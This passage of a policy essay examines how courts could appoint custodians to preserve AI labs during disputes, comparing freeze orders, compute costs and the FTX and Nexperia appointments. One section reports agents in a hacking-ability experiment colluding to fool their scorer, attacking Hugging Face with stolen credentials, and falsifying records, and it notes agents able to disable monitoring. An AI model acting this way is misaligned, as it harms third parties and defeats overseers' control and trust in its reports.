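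An order to preserve the status quo most benefits the faction that holds the logins on the day it is issued. That faction can keep selling the model, use it inside the company and train a successor, whose weights would be new files that the order may not mention. If the case takes six months, the other side could win and receive an intact copy of a model that the lab has already replaced. An order that only freezes the files bars copying, deletion and public release, but someone can still run the model to attack other people's computers without violating the order.

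This may be enough for a short dispute in which both sides trust the current managers to run the business and fear only that someone will take or destroy the files.

### Freezing the operation

An operating freeze stops the faction in charge from gaining an advantage by training a successor model. Customers keep their service and the lab keeps its income. Anyone who wanted the lab to slow down gets a pause without having proved anything, and so has little reason to hurry the case along. Shareholders and staff who were counting on the next model lose out.

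An operating freeze would be expensive because research uses so much of a lab's compute. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. Research made up about four-fifths of the combined total, and a freeze would leave most of what that money buys idle.

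"Training" and "release" are also hard to define in an order. A half-finished training run is easy to pause, because engineers can stop it just after a checkpoint and resume it months later. But some customers pay to adapt a model to their own data, which is both an existing service and a kind of training. Labs also use smaller, separate models to filter requests and answers. When users find a way past a filter, engineers often retrain it, and an order against all training would forbid that repair.

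Internal testing is a larger gap in an order that bars only training and release. Labs run unreleased models for days at a time to see what they can do, and the order would allow these tests because they neither train nor release a model.

### Freezing everything

Only a total freeze stops all misuse on the lab's own machines. The freeze benefits people outside the lab whom the models might have harmed, as well as the lab's rivals. It also temporarily satisfies a faction that would rather nobody had the models.

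If the lab shuts down during the dispute, customers, staff and every owner lose, including whoever eventually wins the case. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, or about $90 million a day. Kahn reports that roughly 80% of that revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. A business that moves its work to a rival during a shutdown may not come back.

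Switching everything off at once can also do damage. Many customers use AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, and an agent cut off halfway may leave a customer's database only partly updated. The custodian should refuse new tasks first and give harmless tasks already running time to finish.

A total freeze does nothing about copies that someone took earlier, and it makes the model and the team lose value faster than either milder order would. A freeze of a few hours or a day could give a custodian time to change the credentials, but one lasting several weeks would be much like the "instant halt" that English judges expect when they appoint a provisional liquidator.

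### Why nobody can store compute

Weights stored on a drive will last for years, but unused computing time can't be recovered, and the lab usually has to pay for it anyway.

A lab that rents 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, at $2.50 an hour each would pay $6 million a day, or $180 million over 30 days, whether or not the chips do any work. Recent prices are slightly higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) cites an index of actual transactions that put the H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, at $2.74 an hour in October.

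| Hourly price per chip | Cost per day | Cost over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 (assumed) | $6.0 million | $180 million |
| $2.74 (H100, actual transactions) | $6.6 million | $197 million |
| $3.53 (H100, median advertised price) | $8.5 million | $254 million |

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a price of $2.82 for the H100, close to the transaction price, and a higher price for a newer chip. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports that rents began to slip in late November as sellers struggled with unsold servers. But a lab with a long fixed-price contract pays the same rate even when market prices change.

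The largest labs pay far more than in this example. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's obligations, which are mostly for computing, fall due in the year after 30 September 2026. That averages $194 million a day, and some of the agreements may require payment for capacity that Anthropic doesn't use. At that rate, Anthropic would owe $5.8 billion over a 30-day freeze, which it has enough cash to pay. A smaller lab might run out of money, and its creditors could then force it into bankruptcy.

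A custodian could reduce the loss by renting spare machines to someone else. Some AI developers already do this, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. The supplier would have to allow it, and engineers would first have to wipe the machines. Courts have long let people sell perishable goods before judgment, and computing time is perishable because unused hours can't be saved. A one-week sublease fits that idea well, but a one-year sublease could leave the winner of the dispute without machines to run the model.

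Ending a contract saves money more slowly. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). If a custodian gave notice on the first day, Anthropic would still owe about $3.7 billion before the contract ended. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Anthropic handed back some chips in November and SpaceX cut its rents. Managers make such changes in ordinary times, but during a dispute, giving up chips may determine whether the lab can train its next model.

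### Contracts that suppliers can end

SpaceX too can give notice without a reason, and it competes with Anthropic in developing AI models. Other supply contracts may let the supplier leave if the customer becomes insolvent, if a court puts someone in charge of its assets, or if control of the company changes hands. Appointing a custodian could trigger such a clause and deprive the lab of the machines the custodian was meant to protect.

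English law gives a provisional liquidator good protection against some of these clauses. The *Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act 2020* added section 233B to the Insolvency Act 1986. When a court appoints a provisional liquidator, any clause that would let a supplier end the contract because of the appointment ceases to have effect. The supplier also can't end the contract on grounds that arose before the appointment, such as a missed bill, or demand payment of old bills as a condition of further supply. It can end the contract if the provisional liquidator consents or a court finds that continuing would cause it hardship. The exclusions mainly cover financial services contracts, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

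Section 233B has several gaps that matter to a lab:

- It lists the procedures that trigger it, and a receiver whom a court appoints under the Senior Courts Act is not on the list.
- Suppliers can still leave over bills that the company misses after the appointment. They can also use a clause that has nothing to do with insolvency, such as SpaceX's 90 days' notice.
- It doesn't mention changes of control. A lab could argue that a change-of-control clause lapses when the appointment itself is the only change, but that argument fails if shares have changed hands.
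- It covers supplies to the company, so the lab's own customers remain free to go.

An older provision, section 233, restricts what suppliers of essentials can demand from a company in an insolvency procedure. The section is reproduced in LexisNexis' *Supplies of gas, water, electricity, etc* (1986). Since October 2015 the essentials have included many IT goods and services, according to CMS's *Administration and the protection of essential supplies*. But the section could be a problem for the provisional liquidator, because it lets such a supplier ask them to guarantee new charges personally, and few accountants would guarantee $6 million a day.

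In the United States, section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code overrides most clauses that end a contract because the company is insolvent, has filed for bankruptcy or has had a receiver appointed over it, but only once a bankruptcy case begins. Morgan Lewis explains that the company can also keep its valuable contracts and reject burdensome ones. A lab could, for example, reject a lease on chips it no longer needs. The Code has no general rule against change-of-control clauses.

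A solvent lab under a Delaware custodian or a receiver gets none of this, because there is no bankruptcy case. The people asking for a custodian should first read the main cloud contracts and, if secrecy allows, get the suppliers' written consent. They could also ask for a narrower appointment, because a custodian who controls access to the weights while the directors stay in office is less likely to trigger a change-of-control clause than one who takes over the whole company.

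### What the lab loses by waiting

A frozen lab falls behind even if every supplier stays. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Tunguz, a venture investor, dates GPT-5.3-Codex to February 2026, and by 8 July OpenAI was running tests on GPT-5.6 Sol. If the company skipped no numbers, it advanced six versions in eleven months, or about one every eight weeks.

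Rival labs release models at a similar pace. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later. A 30-day operating freeze at OpenAI from the day it released GPT-5.1 would have blocked GPT-5.2, its response to both. Based on these dates, a leading model probably stays clearly ahead for one to three months. This is a rough estimate, since version numbers reflect marketing as well as ability, and a model can stay ahead at one kind of task for longer.

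A model remains useful well after better ones appear. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 in service for 22 months, for example. But an ageing model earns less. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices plunged in 2026 because of cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) calculates that the cheapest open-weight model of similar ability completes a task for about a fifth of a closed model's cost. A frozen lab could respond by cutting its prices, since it couldn't offer a better model to justify the old ones.

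If a lab uses AI to speed up its own AI research, progress builds on itself, and a two-month pause could also leave the lab more than two months behind. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's securities filing, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can speed up its research in this way.

For a solvent lab, a quicker trial or a narrower freeze would usually be a better response to this loss of value than a sale like Versilia's.

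Staff may be harder to keep than customers. Researchers with no compute have little reason to stay, and courts don't order people to keep working for an employer. California bans almost all clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. A custodian can hold departing engineers to their duty to keep secrets but can't stop them from working for a rival lab.

The wording of the order also affects staff. AI labs pay their staff partly in shares, and status quo orders often restrict new share issues, so the judge would need to exempt routine grants. A file freeze leaves everyone with work to do, an operating freeze idles the researchers first, and a total freeze idles nearly everyone, including the engineers the custodian needs for security repairs.

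### What a passive holder would leave undone

A custodian who read the job as narrowly as possible would lock up the weights, check their hashes every week and touch nothing else. The files would stay intact while the systems around them became more dangerous.

The software a lab runs has flaws that attackers discover. When a supplier publishes a security patch, attackers can study it to learn what it fixes and then look for systems that haven't installed it. A custodian who treated any change to the servers as a breach of the status quo would block these patches, making the weights easier to steal each week.

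Stolen passwords and keys have to stop working at once. Anthropic took 90 minutes to contain the contractors' unauthorised access after learning of it. A custodian who first had to ask both factions or a judge would take much longer, and the thief could use the model in the meantime.

A model already on sale may turn out to be harmful if, for example, users find a reliable way to get weapon instructions from it or an update makes it give dangerous medical advice. Engineers would normally block the requests, restore the previous version or withdraw the model. The harm continues if the custodian has removed the managers who make these decisions and won't decide in their place.

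Someone needs to watch the agents that are already running, because they act for hours or days without a person approving each step and don't stop when a court changes who is in charge. Watching them is difficult even for the people who built them. According to Boone, California's attorney general noted in his suit that OpenAI had reported internal agents that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The custodian should therefore be able to cut off machines without relying on the lab's own monitoring software. The cloud supplier could provide a way to do this.

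### A research system that nobody told to attack

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which led to California's suit, began as a routine test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI began an experiment on 8 July to measure the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents running on several models. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began to look for ways to cheat.

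That evening, some agents found they could leave messages for one another through a shared software service. About 1,200 eventually took part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work of fooling the automatic scorer, and one agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others. More batches of agents started on 10 and 11 July, and many found the message board too. On the 11th, agents began to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 joined in. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Boone. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on the 12th, and METR doesn't know why so many stopped at the same time.

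Suppose a court had put a custodian in charge of OpenAI on 9 July. Under a file freeze, the hashes of the stored weights would have matched throughout the attack. An operating freeze that barred only training and release would have let the tests continue and the later batches start. A total freeze would have ended the experiment two days before the attack began, but it would also have stopped a great deal of harmless work.

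An operating freeze could have done the same with fewer drawbacks if it had also barred new internal experiments and required someone to review those already running. The review would have been hard because the 1,200 agents were a small part of a very large experiment, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack anyone. METR had more than a thousand agent records to read and delegated much of the work to AI agents that it said were often unreliable. A custodian short of time and staff would do better to pause experiments that involve hacking or internet access and review the records afterwards.

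The custodian should also save those records somewhere the agents can't reach. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, although each change it saw was small. A custodian who leaves running agents alone may lose evidence that the court will need.

### Which acts are preservation

One way to sort the custodian's possible acts is by whether both sides would want them done if they didn't yet know who would win. Both would want a stolen password cancelled, but they wouldn't agree on releasing a new model if that was what they were fighting about. The custodian also needs a much better reason to do something a judge can't reverse.

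| Act | Preservation or disputed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Installing security patches, cancelling stolen credentials, keeping backups and logs | Preservation | Both sides need the system secure |
| Paying staff and cloud suppliers | Preservation | Nonpayment could cost the winner the team or the machines |
| Stopping agents that break into systems or escape their limits | Preservation | Outsiders are at risk, and the lab can repeat the work later |
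| Restoring an earlier version of a service after a harmful update | Preservation | Customers get back what they had before |
| Retraining a safety filter | Preservation if it repairs a known gap | A stricter filter could also impose one side's policy |
| Pausing a training run at a checkpoint | Preservation for a short time | The run can resume, but the idle compute is lost |
| Finishing a training run | Disputed | It creates a new and perhaps more dangerous model |
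| Releasing a new model | Disputed | Nobody can recall published weights, and even a service may be hard to withdraw |
| Giving up compute contracts or subletting for months | Disputed | The winner may need the capacity |
| Paying large bonuses to keep staff | Disputed | The money may reward one faction |
| Deleting a model because it seems dangerous | Disputed | The court can't restore it |

"Disputed" means that the custodian should ask the court before acting, and the judge may well approve. If half the researchers are about to resign, both sides might quickly agree to the bonuses.

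Withdrawing a model from sale is the hardest case, because the two sides may be fighting about the model's safety. If a charity says a model is too dangerous to sell and the chief executive disagrees, either withdrawing it or leaving it on sale gives one side what it wants before trial. American courts often define the status quo as the last uncontested state of affairs before the dispute. Under that definition, a model that was already on sale before the dispute would stay on sale, and one that a faction rushed out afterwards would be withdrawn.

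New evidence of serious harm should override that starting point. If users start getting working instructions for a weapon from the model, the custodian should block those requests immediately, tell both sides and the court the same day, and let a judge decide whether the block stays. If blocking those requests works, it is better than withdrawing the whole model because it interferes less with the question the court has to decide.

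Even when a model is dangerous, a custodian does not have to delete it to stop the lab's machines from running it. The custodian can take the model offline, encrypt the weights and keep them in storage. If the court later decides that the model should not exist, someone can delete the weights then.

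## What happened when courts put outsiders in charge at FTX's Bahamian company and at Nexperia?

Judges in both cases acted within a day and gave their appointees wide legal authority, but the appointees then spent months trying to get access to data, money and factories that other people controlled. In November 2022 a court in the Bahamas put a provisional liquidator in charge of part of FTX, a collapsing crypto exchange. In October 2025 judges in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, and gave an administrator almost all of its owner's votes.

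Neither company builds AI models, but FTX's assets were digital and it ran on rented cloud servers, and Nexperia was a working business whose owner and managers were fighting over who should run it.

### Two days in Nassau

FTX was the world's third-largest crypto exchange by volume. Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded it in 2019. In 2021, the group began moving its management from Hong Kong to a new subsidiary in the Bahamas, FTX Digital Markets. The founders and many senior programmers became employees of that subsidiary, while other FTX companies kept the contracts for the servers and software.

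On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published a leaked balance sheet of Alameda Research, a trading firm in the FTX group. Much of Alameda's wealth was in FTT, a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX. On 9 November Ryan Salame, a director of FTX Digital, told the Securities Commission of The Bahamas that FTX had sent customers' assets to Alameda without their consent.

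The commission suspended FTX Digital's licence the next day and petitioned to wind the company up. The Supreme Court of The Bahamas appointed Brian Simms KC, a local lawyer, as provisional liquidator the same day, and two PwC accountants joined him on the 14th. Under the court's orders, the existing managers kept only the authority that the liquidators chose to leave them. The liquidators could take any action they thought appropriate to maintain the value of the company's assets, including those it managed for others.

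This authority did not give the liquidators control of the tokens. Whoever knows the secret key to a digital wallet controls the crypto tokens in it, and a court order doesn't reveal the key. The liquidators secured no substantial digital assets in the first 48 hours, according to FTX Digital Markets' *First Interim Report and Accounts of the Provisional Liquidators* (2023). They did get employees to switch off trading and withdrawals. On or around 12 November, hackers took $323 million from the exchange.

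By then the commission had decided that appointing a provisional liquidator was not enough to protect customers, given the risk of hacking. On Saturday the 12th it obtained a court order allowing it to have the remaining tokens moved to its own wallets, which it had set up with the security company Fireblocks. It then told Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang, the chief technology officer, to make the transfers.

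Two days after the court ended their authority over the company, these two men were still the people who could move its assets, and they did as the commission told them. If they had refused, the commission could have gone back to court, but the judge could not have moved the tokens either. The liquidators ended up with a small number of tokens in one wallet. The commission held the rest of what the transfer had saved, on trust for FTX Digital or whoever else turned out to own it.

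### How much the regulator held

At the end of December 2022 the commission announced that it had received tokens worth more than $3.5 billion at market prices when they were transferred. The American FTX companies, by then in a separate bankruptcy, replied a day later that the tokens had been worth $296 million. In January they listed the commission's holding at $426 million.

The commission's figure of $3.5 billion was almost twelve times the first American estimate. Much of the holding was FTT, which had lost about 90% of its price in the week before the transfer. Few people still wanted to buy it, so even the lower estimates assumed that someone could have sold a huge number of tokens at the quoted price. The valuation also mattered politically, because the American companies had accused the Bahamian authorities of taking assets that weren't theirs, and a higher figure made the rescue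 look more successful.

A custodian of model weights would have even less market pricing to rely on, so it would be better to report the files' hashes to the court than a valuation.

### The other bankruptcy

On 11 November, the day after Simms's appointment, Bankman-Fried handed control of FTX's other companies to John J. Ray III, a specialist in corporate collapses. FTX Digital's parent, FTX Trading, and 133 related companies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 11 and 14 November. FTX Digital stayed out because it was already in provisional liquidation. The exchange now had two sets of insolvency officers in two countries, and each set had to collect assets for its own creditors.

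Ray's side got the passwords. Around 12 November, FTX Digital's employees found that they could no longer log in to their systems. The liquidators understood that staff acting for the American companies had revoked the credentials. Email, internal chat, shared documents, accounting and the trading platform ran on cloud services, and none of the main cloud accounts were in FTX Digital's name. Some employees wanted to give the liquidators the company's records but couldn't open them. The liquidators could not immediately reach the group's head of IT, who worked for another FTX company.

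Even a cooperative American team would have struggled to separate out FTX Digital's data. The exchange used one computer system for customers of several FTX companies and did not assign each customer to one company. The wallets also mixed assets, so the liquidators could not tell from a wallet's contents which company or customers owned them.

The liquidators got little help from the written records. FTX Digital's latest balance sheet, dated 5 October 2022, left out digital assets. Bankman-Fried and Wang supplied different lists of tokens, and neither explained how he had made his. The liquidators found transfers of $5.6 billion to FTX Trading and $2.1 billion to Alameda but could not rule out that some of this was ordinary customer withdrawals.

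Most of the 49 foreign employees had left the Bahamas around the time of the appointment, and several important people refused to answer questions because of the criminal investigations. Forensic investigators reached the head office on 15 November and began collecting laptops, phones and other devices, eventually securing or copying 83. They could not read some of the encrypted machines because they had no access to the employees who had set up the encryption. The liquidators rebuilt much of the company's records from files that staff had happened to save on their own computers.

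| What the liquidators wanted | Who could hand it over | Position on 8 February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' tokens | Bankman-Fried and Wang, at first | Mostly with the regulator, the American companies or the hackers |
| $46.7 million in the token USDT | Tether, which issues it | Still frozen by Tether |
| Trading data, email and chat | The American companies | Agreed in principle, not yet delivered |
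| $143.2 million in American bank accounts | The banks, which wanted an American court order first | Seized by the US Department of Justice |
| $76.3 million in other bank accounts | The banks | $21.5 million received, nearly all the rest on its way |

The money in American banks shows how little a foreign appointment may achieve on its own. The banks would not release it until an American court had recognised the Bahamian case, which is the step that failed for Global Cord Blood. The liquidators were still waiting when the Department of Justice took all of the money between 28 and 30 December, and they found out three weeks later.

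### An agreement, and then a lawsuit

The liquidators applied for recognition in New York in mid-November. Ray's side opposed them and had the case moved to Delaware. It told the court it had credible evidence that the Bahamian government had directed unauthorised access to FTX's systems to take digital assets. The Bahamian court had approved the regulator's transfer to preserve assets, but the American officers thought it looked like someone was emptying the estate they had just taken over.

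In December the liquidators asked the Delaware court to order the American companies to give them five kinds of records, including trading data and staff emails. On 6 January 2023 the two sides signed an agreement to share information, subject to confidentiality, and to let the liquidators lead the sale of FTX's 52 Bahamian properties, which the group had bought for about $255 million. The Delaware and Bahamian courts both had to approve it. On 8 February, 90 days after Simms's appointment, the liquidators still couldn't get into several of the main systems.

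In May the liquidators gave the court a less positive account in FTX Digital Markets' *Second Interim Report and Accounts of the Provisional Liquidators* (2023). They had won American recognition, both courts had approved the agreement, and some trading data had arrived. But they still had no access to employees' emails, chats and shared files, and weren't sure the trading data was complete. On 19 March, the night before a hearing in the Bahamas, the American companies had sued FTX Digital in Delaware, asking the court there to declare that FTX Digital had no ownership interest in any of their property.

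This is one side's account of a bitter dispute. The American companies believed that FTX Digital owned very little, so in their view the liquidators were asking for other people's records. The two sides did not settle until December 2023.

By this stage, everyone obstructing the liquidators was acting under some lawful authority. A custodian of an AI lab could likewise face honest opponents who have the passwords and an order from another court. People usually imagine a rogue engineer or a dismissed executive defying the court, which is a different problem.

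### How six months became a year

The liquidators wrote in February 2023 that a provisional liquidation might ordinarily finish within six months of the petition, but they recommended another six. A winding-up order would probably have caused FTX Digital to lose its suspended licence and ended many of its contracts, and they wanted to keep open the possibility of restarting the exchange. The provisional stage lasted until 10 November 2023, exactly a year after it began, when the court ordered the company's winding up.

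Within three months, the liquidators' work had also expanded from trying to secure tokens to talking with possible buyers of the trading platform and investigating who owned its code. They kept 33 employees for about 11 weeks, partly so that a restart would remain possible, and then reduced the number to 16. The court's orders were broad enough to cover this. Bahamian law did not require the liquidators to report to the court periodically, but they offered to because of the public interest in the case.

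None of this looks improper. The extra time came from real difficulties, and shutting everything down in the first week could have destroyed value for customers. But a judge who appoints a custodian of an AI lab for "a few weeks" should expect to hear similar, and quite possibly good, reasons for extending the appointment.

### Tokens are easier to take than weights

Appointing an outsider was easier at FTX than it would be at an AI lab. FTX was short of about $8 billion, an insider had reported that customers' assets were missing, and a regulator with statutory powers brought the petition. None of this would be true of a solvent lab in a boardroom fight.

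Taking control of the assets was also easier than it would be with model weights, despite everything that went wrong. Once Bankman-Fried and Wang had moved tokens to the commission's wallets, their old keys could no longer move those tokens. When the commission saw the tokens arrive, it knew it had shut out the old management. A custodian receiving a lab's weights could not be sure of that.

Tokens also leave a public trail on the blockchain, a shared record of transactions, so the liquidators could follow many transfers even though they had no access to FTX's internal systems for months. Tether could freeze its tokens remotely. No one can track or freeze model weights in these ways.

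A custodian at an AI lab would face almost the same problem with cloud accounts. If the court order covered only the company that employs the engineers, the custodian would be in roughly the same position as the FTX liquidators, with helpful staff who couldn't log in. Judges could reduce this risk by naming every group company that has a cloud account and by binding the cloud supplier from the first day. They would have more trouble if one of those companies then went into bankruptcy in another court.

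### How Nexperia's owner lost its votes

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen and once part of Philips, makes simple chips such as transistors and diodes, which carmakers use in very large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in stages between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Zhang Xuezheng, who controls Wingtech, was Nexperia's chief executive.

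By 2025 the American government was restricting trade with Wingtech. In June, American officials warned the Netherlands that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed, according to court papers described in DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). On 30 September the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency supply law to forbid major changes at Nexperia, because it feared Wingtech would move parts of the company to China.

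The next day, Nexperia's European managers filed a separate complaint about Zhang with the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. The judges immediately suspended Zhang and removed Wingtech's control, then confirmed the measures on 7 October after an emergency hearing. They found "valid reasons to doubt sound management", as quoted in Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked* (2025).

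The judges appointed Guido Dierick as a temporary non-executive director with a casting vote, and made the lawyer Arnold Croiset van Uchelen administrator of all but one of Nexperia's shares. Yuching Holding, a Wingtech subsidiary, still owns the shares, but the administrator votes them for as long as the case lasts. The judges left Yuching in control of one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive shareholder information, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*.

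This Dutch procedure is closer to the proposal for an AI lab than anything available in England or Delaware. The judges needed reasons to doubt how Nexperia was being run, and they had to believe the measures were necessary for the company or the investigation. Nobody had to ask them to close the company or show that it was insolvent or deadlocked. A court could put a Dutch AI lab under an administrator within a day on the same grounds. But OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so their directors couldn't use this procedure.

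### The court's reasons

In February 2026, after a public hearing in January, the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept all its measures in place. It found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care. The managers had told the court in 2025 that Zhang pressed Nexperia to order far more silicon wafers than it needed from a Shanghai factory he also controlled.

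The judges also saw indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation under the threat of sanctions. Nexperia had stopped honoring agreements with the Dutch economics ministry. Zhang's side had reduced the powers of European managers and announced their dismissal. The investigation will examine these matters, so the February findings are reasons to investigate, not a final verdict on Zhang.

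The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave another reason for leaving the outsiders in charge. Since the first measures, the Chinese parts of the company had split from the European and Southeast Asian parts, which had severely disrupted production and put deliveries at risk. The judges thought Nexperia now needed calm, as well as decisive managers who were not involved in the dispute with its shareholder.

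That reasoning is sensible, but the court continued its intervention partly because of the split, which came after it had first intervened. The judges' measures were not the only cause of the split, since the Dutch government and China had also acted. Still, an interim appointment can create new problems that then become a reason to keep it in place.

### Factories the court could not reach

China responded to the Dutch government's order by blocking exports of Nexperia's Chinese-made chips, which stalled European car production lines for several weeks (DutchNews.nl, 2026). Nexperia's Chinese unit told its staff they could refuse instructions from the Dutch head office. The head office stopped sending silicon wafers to its plant in Dongguan, in southern China, which had been turning most of them into finished chips.

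The Dutch government suspended its own order in November 2025 and exports resumed, but the company did not reunite. A year later the court's appointees said that the Chinese subsidiaries had in effect separated from the rest of the group and that Wingtech now controlled them. Nexperia still legally owned those subsidiaries, and the administrator had nearly all the votes in Nexperia.

In October 2026, Nexperia's head office complained that its requests for financial information about its own Chinese companies had received no proper answer, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026). The FTX liquidators had also struggled to get information when the American companies closed their accounts.

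In early November 2026, Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of the Chinese Nexperia companies in Amsterdam. It says they built a competing supply chain in China, and it is seeking $2 billion in damages. Wingtech rejects the allegations and the damages calculation, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). The court has yet to decide whether Wingtech broke any agreement, but there is little doubt that the business is divided. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace what it lost.

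Wingtech had sued in Dongguan in May 2026 for 8 billion yuan in compensation and the return of its control over Nexperia. In August, before any trial, the Dongguan court froze about 2.14 billion yuan in assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment company, ITEC, including stakes in Chinese subsidiaries. Like the Enterprise Chamber's measures, the freeze was meant to keep the situation stable until judgment, so courts in two countries were now preserving parts of the same company for opposite sides.

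Nexperia (2026) responded that the freeze did not affect the daily operations of the company or its subsidiaries. That may be true, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because the head office had already lost practical control of the Chinese subsidiaries.

### From holding votes to looking for investors

By November 2026 the appointees had been in place for 13 months, and their role was changing.

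On 4 November Wingtech told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that the court's appointees had proposed a plan called "Two Circles". Under the plan, Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest, which outside investors would control. Wingtech called this expropriation. The appointees complained that Wingtech had misrepresented confidential talks, though they did not name the plan, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

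A week later the Enterprise Chamber confirmed that the appointees could explore long-term solutions. The appointees announced that they would ask investors about taking a majority or minority stake, which they say falls within the powers the court has confirmed (Nieuws.nl, *Nexperia peilt interesse in verkoop van aandelen*, 2026). They said they had not decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership and were not currently preparing to sell a majority. Stefan Tilger, the interim chief executive, still thought the company could reunite with its Chinese operations, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

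The ruling of 11 November restricts Wingtech much more than the original measures did:

- Wingtech must withdraw two claims from its Dongguan lawsuit within seven days. One demands an end to the Dutch investigation, and the other demands all the shares in Nexperia's main Dutch operating company, free of charge, if the investigation continues.
- It may not use a Dongguan ruling of 2 November to stop Nexperia from selling assets or intellectual property, or to block the search for a long-term solution.
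- It may not obstruct Nexperia's partnerships, expansion or financing.
- It must let the appointees approach investors, and may not talk to those investors itself without the appointees' written consent.

Wingtech says most breaches carry a fine of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €100 million for each obligation and €300 million in total. A fine charged daily would reach the €100 million limit in 20 days. The total limit is about 7% of what Wingtech paid for Nexperia, so a determined owner might choose to disobey and pay the fines.

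According to Nexperia's account of the ruling, the judges found that Wingtech had undermined their earlier decisions and had meant to weaken the appointees' position, and they called this an "abuse of law". Evertiq, citing Wingtech's filing, reports that the judges rejected the rest of Nexperia's requests, so the appointees did not get everything the company had sought on their behalf.

Nobody has sold anything, and the appointees may hear from investors and conclude that Wingtech should remain the owner. But the administrator began with a temporary right to vote Wingtech's shares, and the appointees are now looking for people who might buy a controlling stake. They might not need to sell Wingtech's shares to give an investor control. Shareholders of a Dutch private company normally decide whether to issue new shares, so whoever has the votes could in principle approve issuing enough to an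 investor to leave Wingtech with a minority. Wingtech would certainly challenge that, and the Enterprise Chamber might not allow it.

### Wingtech's objections

Wingtech appealed against the first measures on 26 November 2025. According to Just Auto, it argued that the judges had decided "in a single day" and that the Dutch state's part in the case made the procedure unfair. Wingtech also said that the court had gone beyond its remit and relied too much on Nexperia's own managers, and it invited the two appointees to China for talks (Saha, 2025, *Wingtech invites Nexperia custodians to China amid ongoing control dispute*).

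The complaint about speed is reasonable for the first day, because a court that acts before hearing both sides depends on whoever reaches it first, in this case the European managers. The complaint is weaker against the later measures, because the Enterprise Chamber held an emergency hearing within a week and a public hearing in January. At the January hearing, lawyers for Zhang and Wingtech argued against an investigation and said that the government's intervention had "blindsided" Wingtech, according to The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*.

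The state's role is harder to judge. In *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Government of the Netherlands denies any responsibility for the suspension or the share transfer and notes that individual board members brought the case. The judges later said the minister's order had played no part in their decision. But the ministry wrote to the court on 1 October and urged "rapid intervention" five days later, according to a timeline in Caixin Global's *Wingtech demands return of Nexperia control after Dutch freeze pause* (2025).

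Both accounts could be right, since a government can encourage a case that it neither started nor decided. The court's measures stayed in force after the government suspended its own order, which is some evidence that the judges weren't just carrying out government policy. That probably won't persuade many people in China, which matters because a custodian needs cooperation from people on both sides.

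Wingtech describes the appointees' plans as discrimination against a Chinese investor. The appointees reply that export controls in several major countries would seriously threaten Nexperia's ability to keep operating if Wingtech regained control. This may be a correct business judgment, but it is also an argument about who ought to own Nexperia, which goes beyond keeping the company safe until the investigation ends.

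Wingtech also rejects the November 2026 ruling. It says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The fines may still influence a company with property or business in Europe, but they don't let the Amsterdam judges send anyone into the Dongguan factory.

Wingtech, Nexperia's owner, lost 623 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, after a profit of 1.5 billion yuan in the same period of 2025, and its shares fell by more than 70% during the year. Yicai Global attributes this to the dispute over Nexperia, though Wingtech's other businesses also affect its results.

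### The same measures at an AI lab

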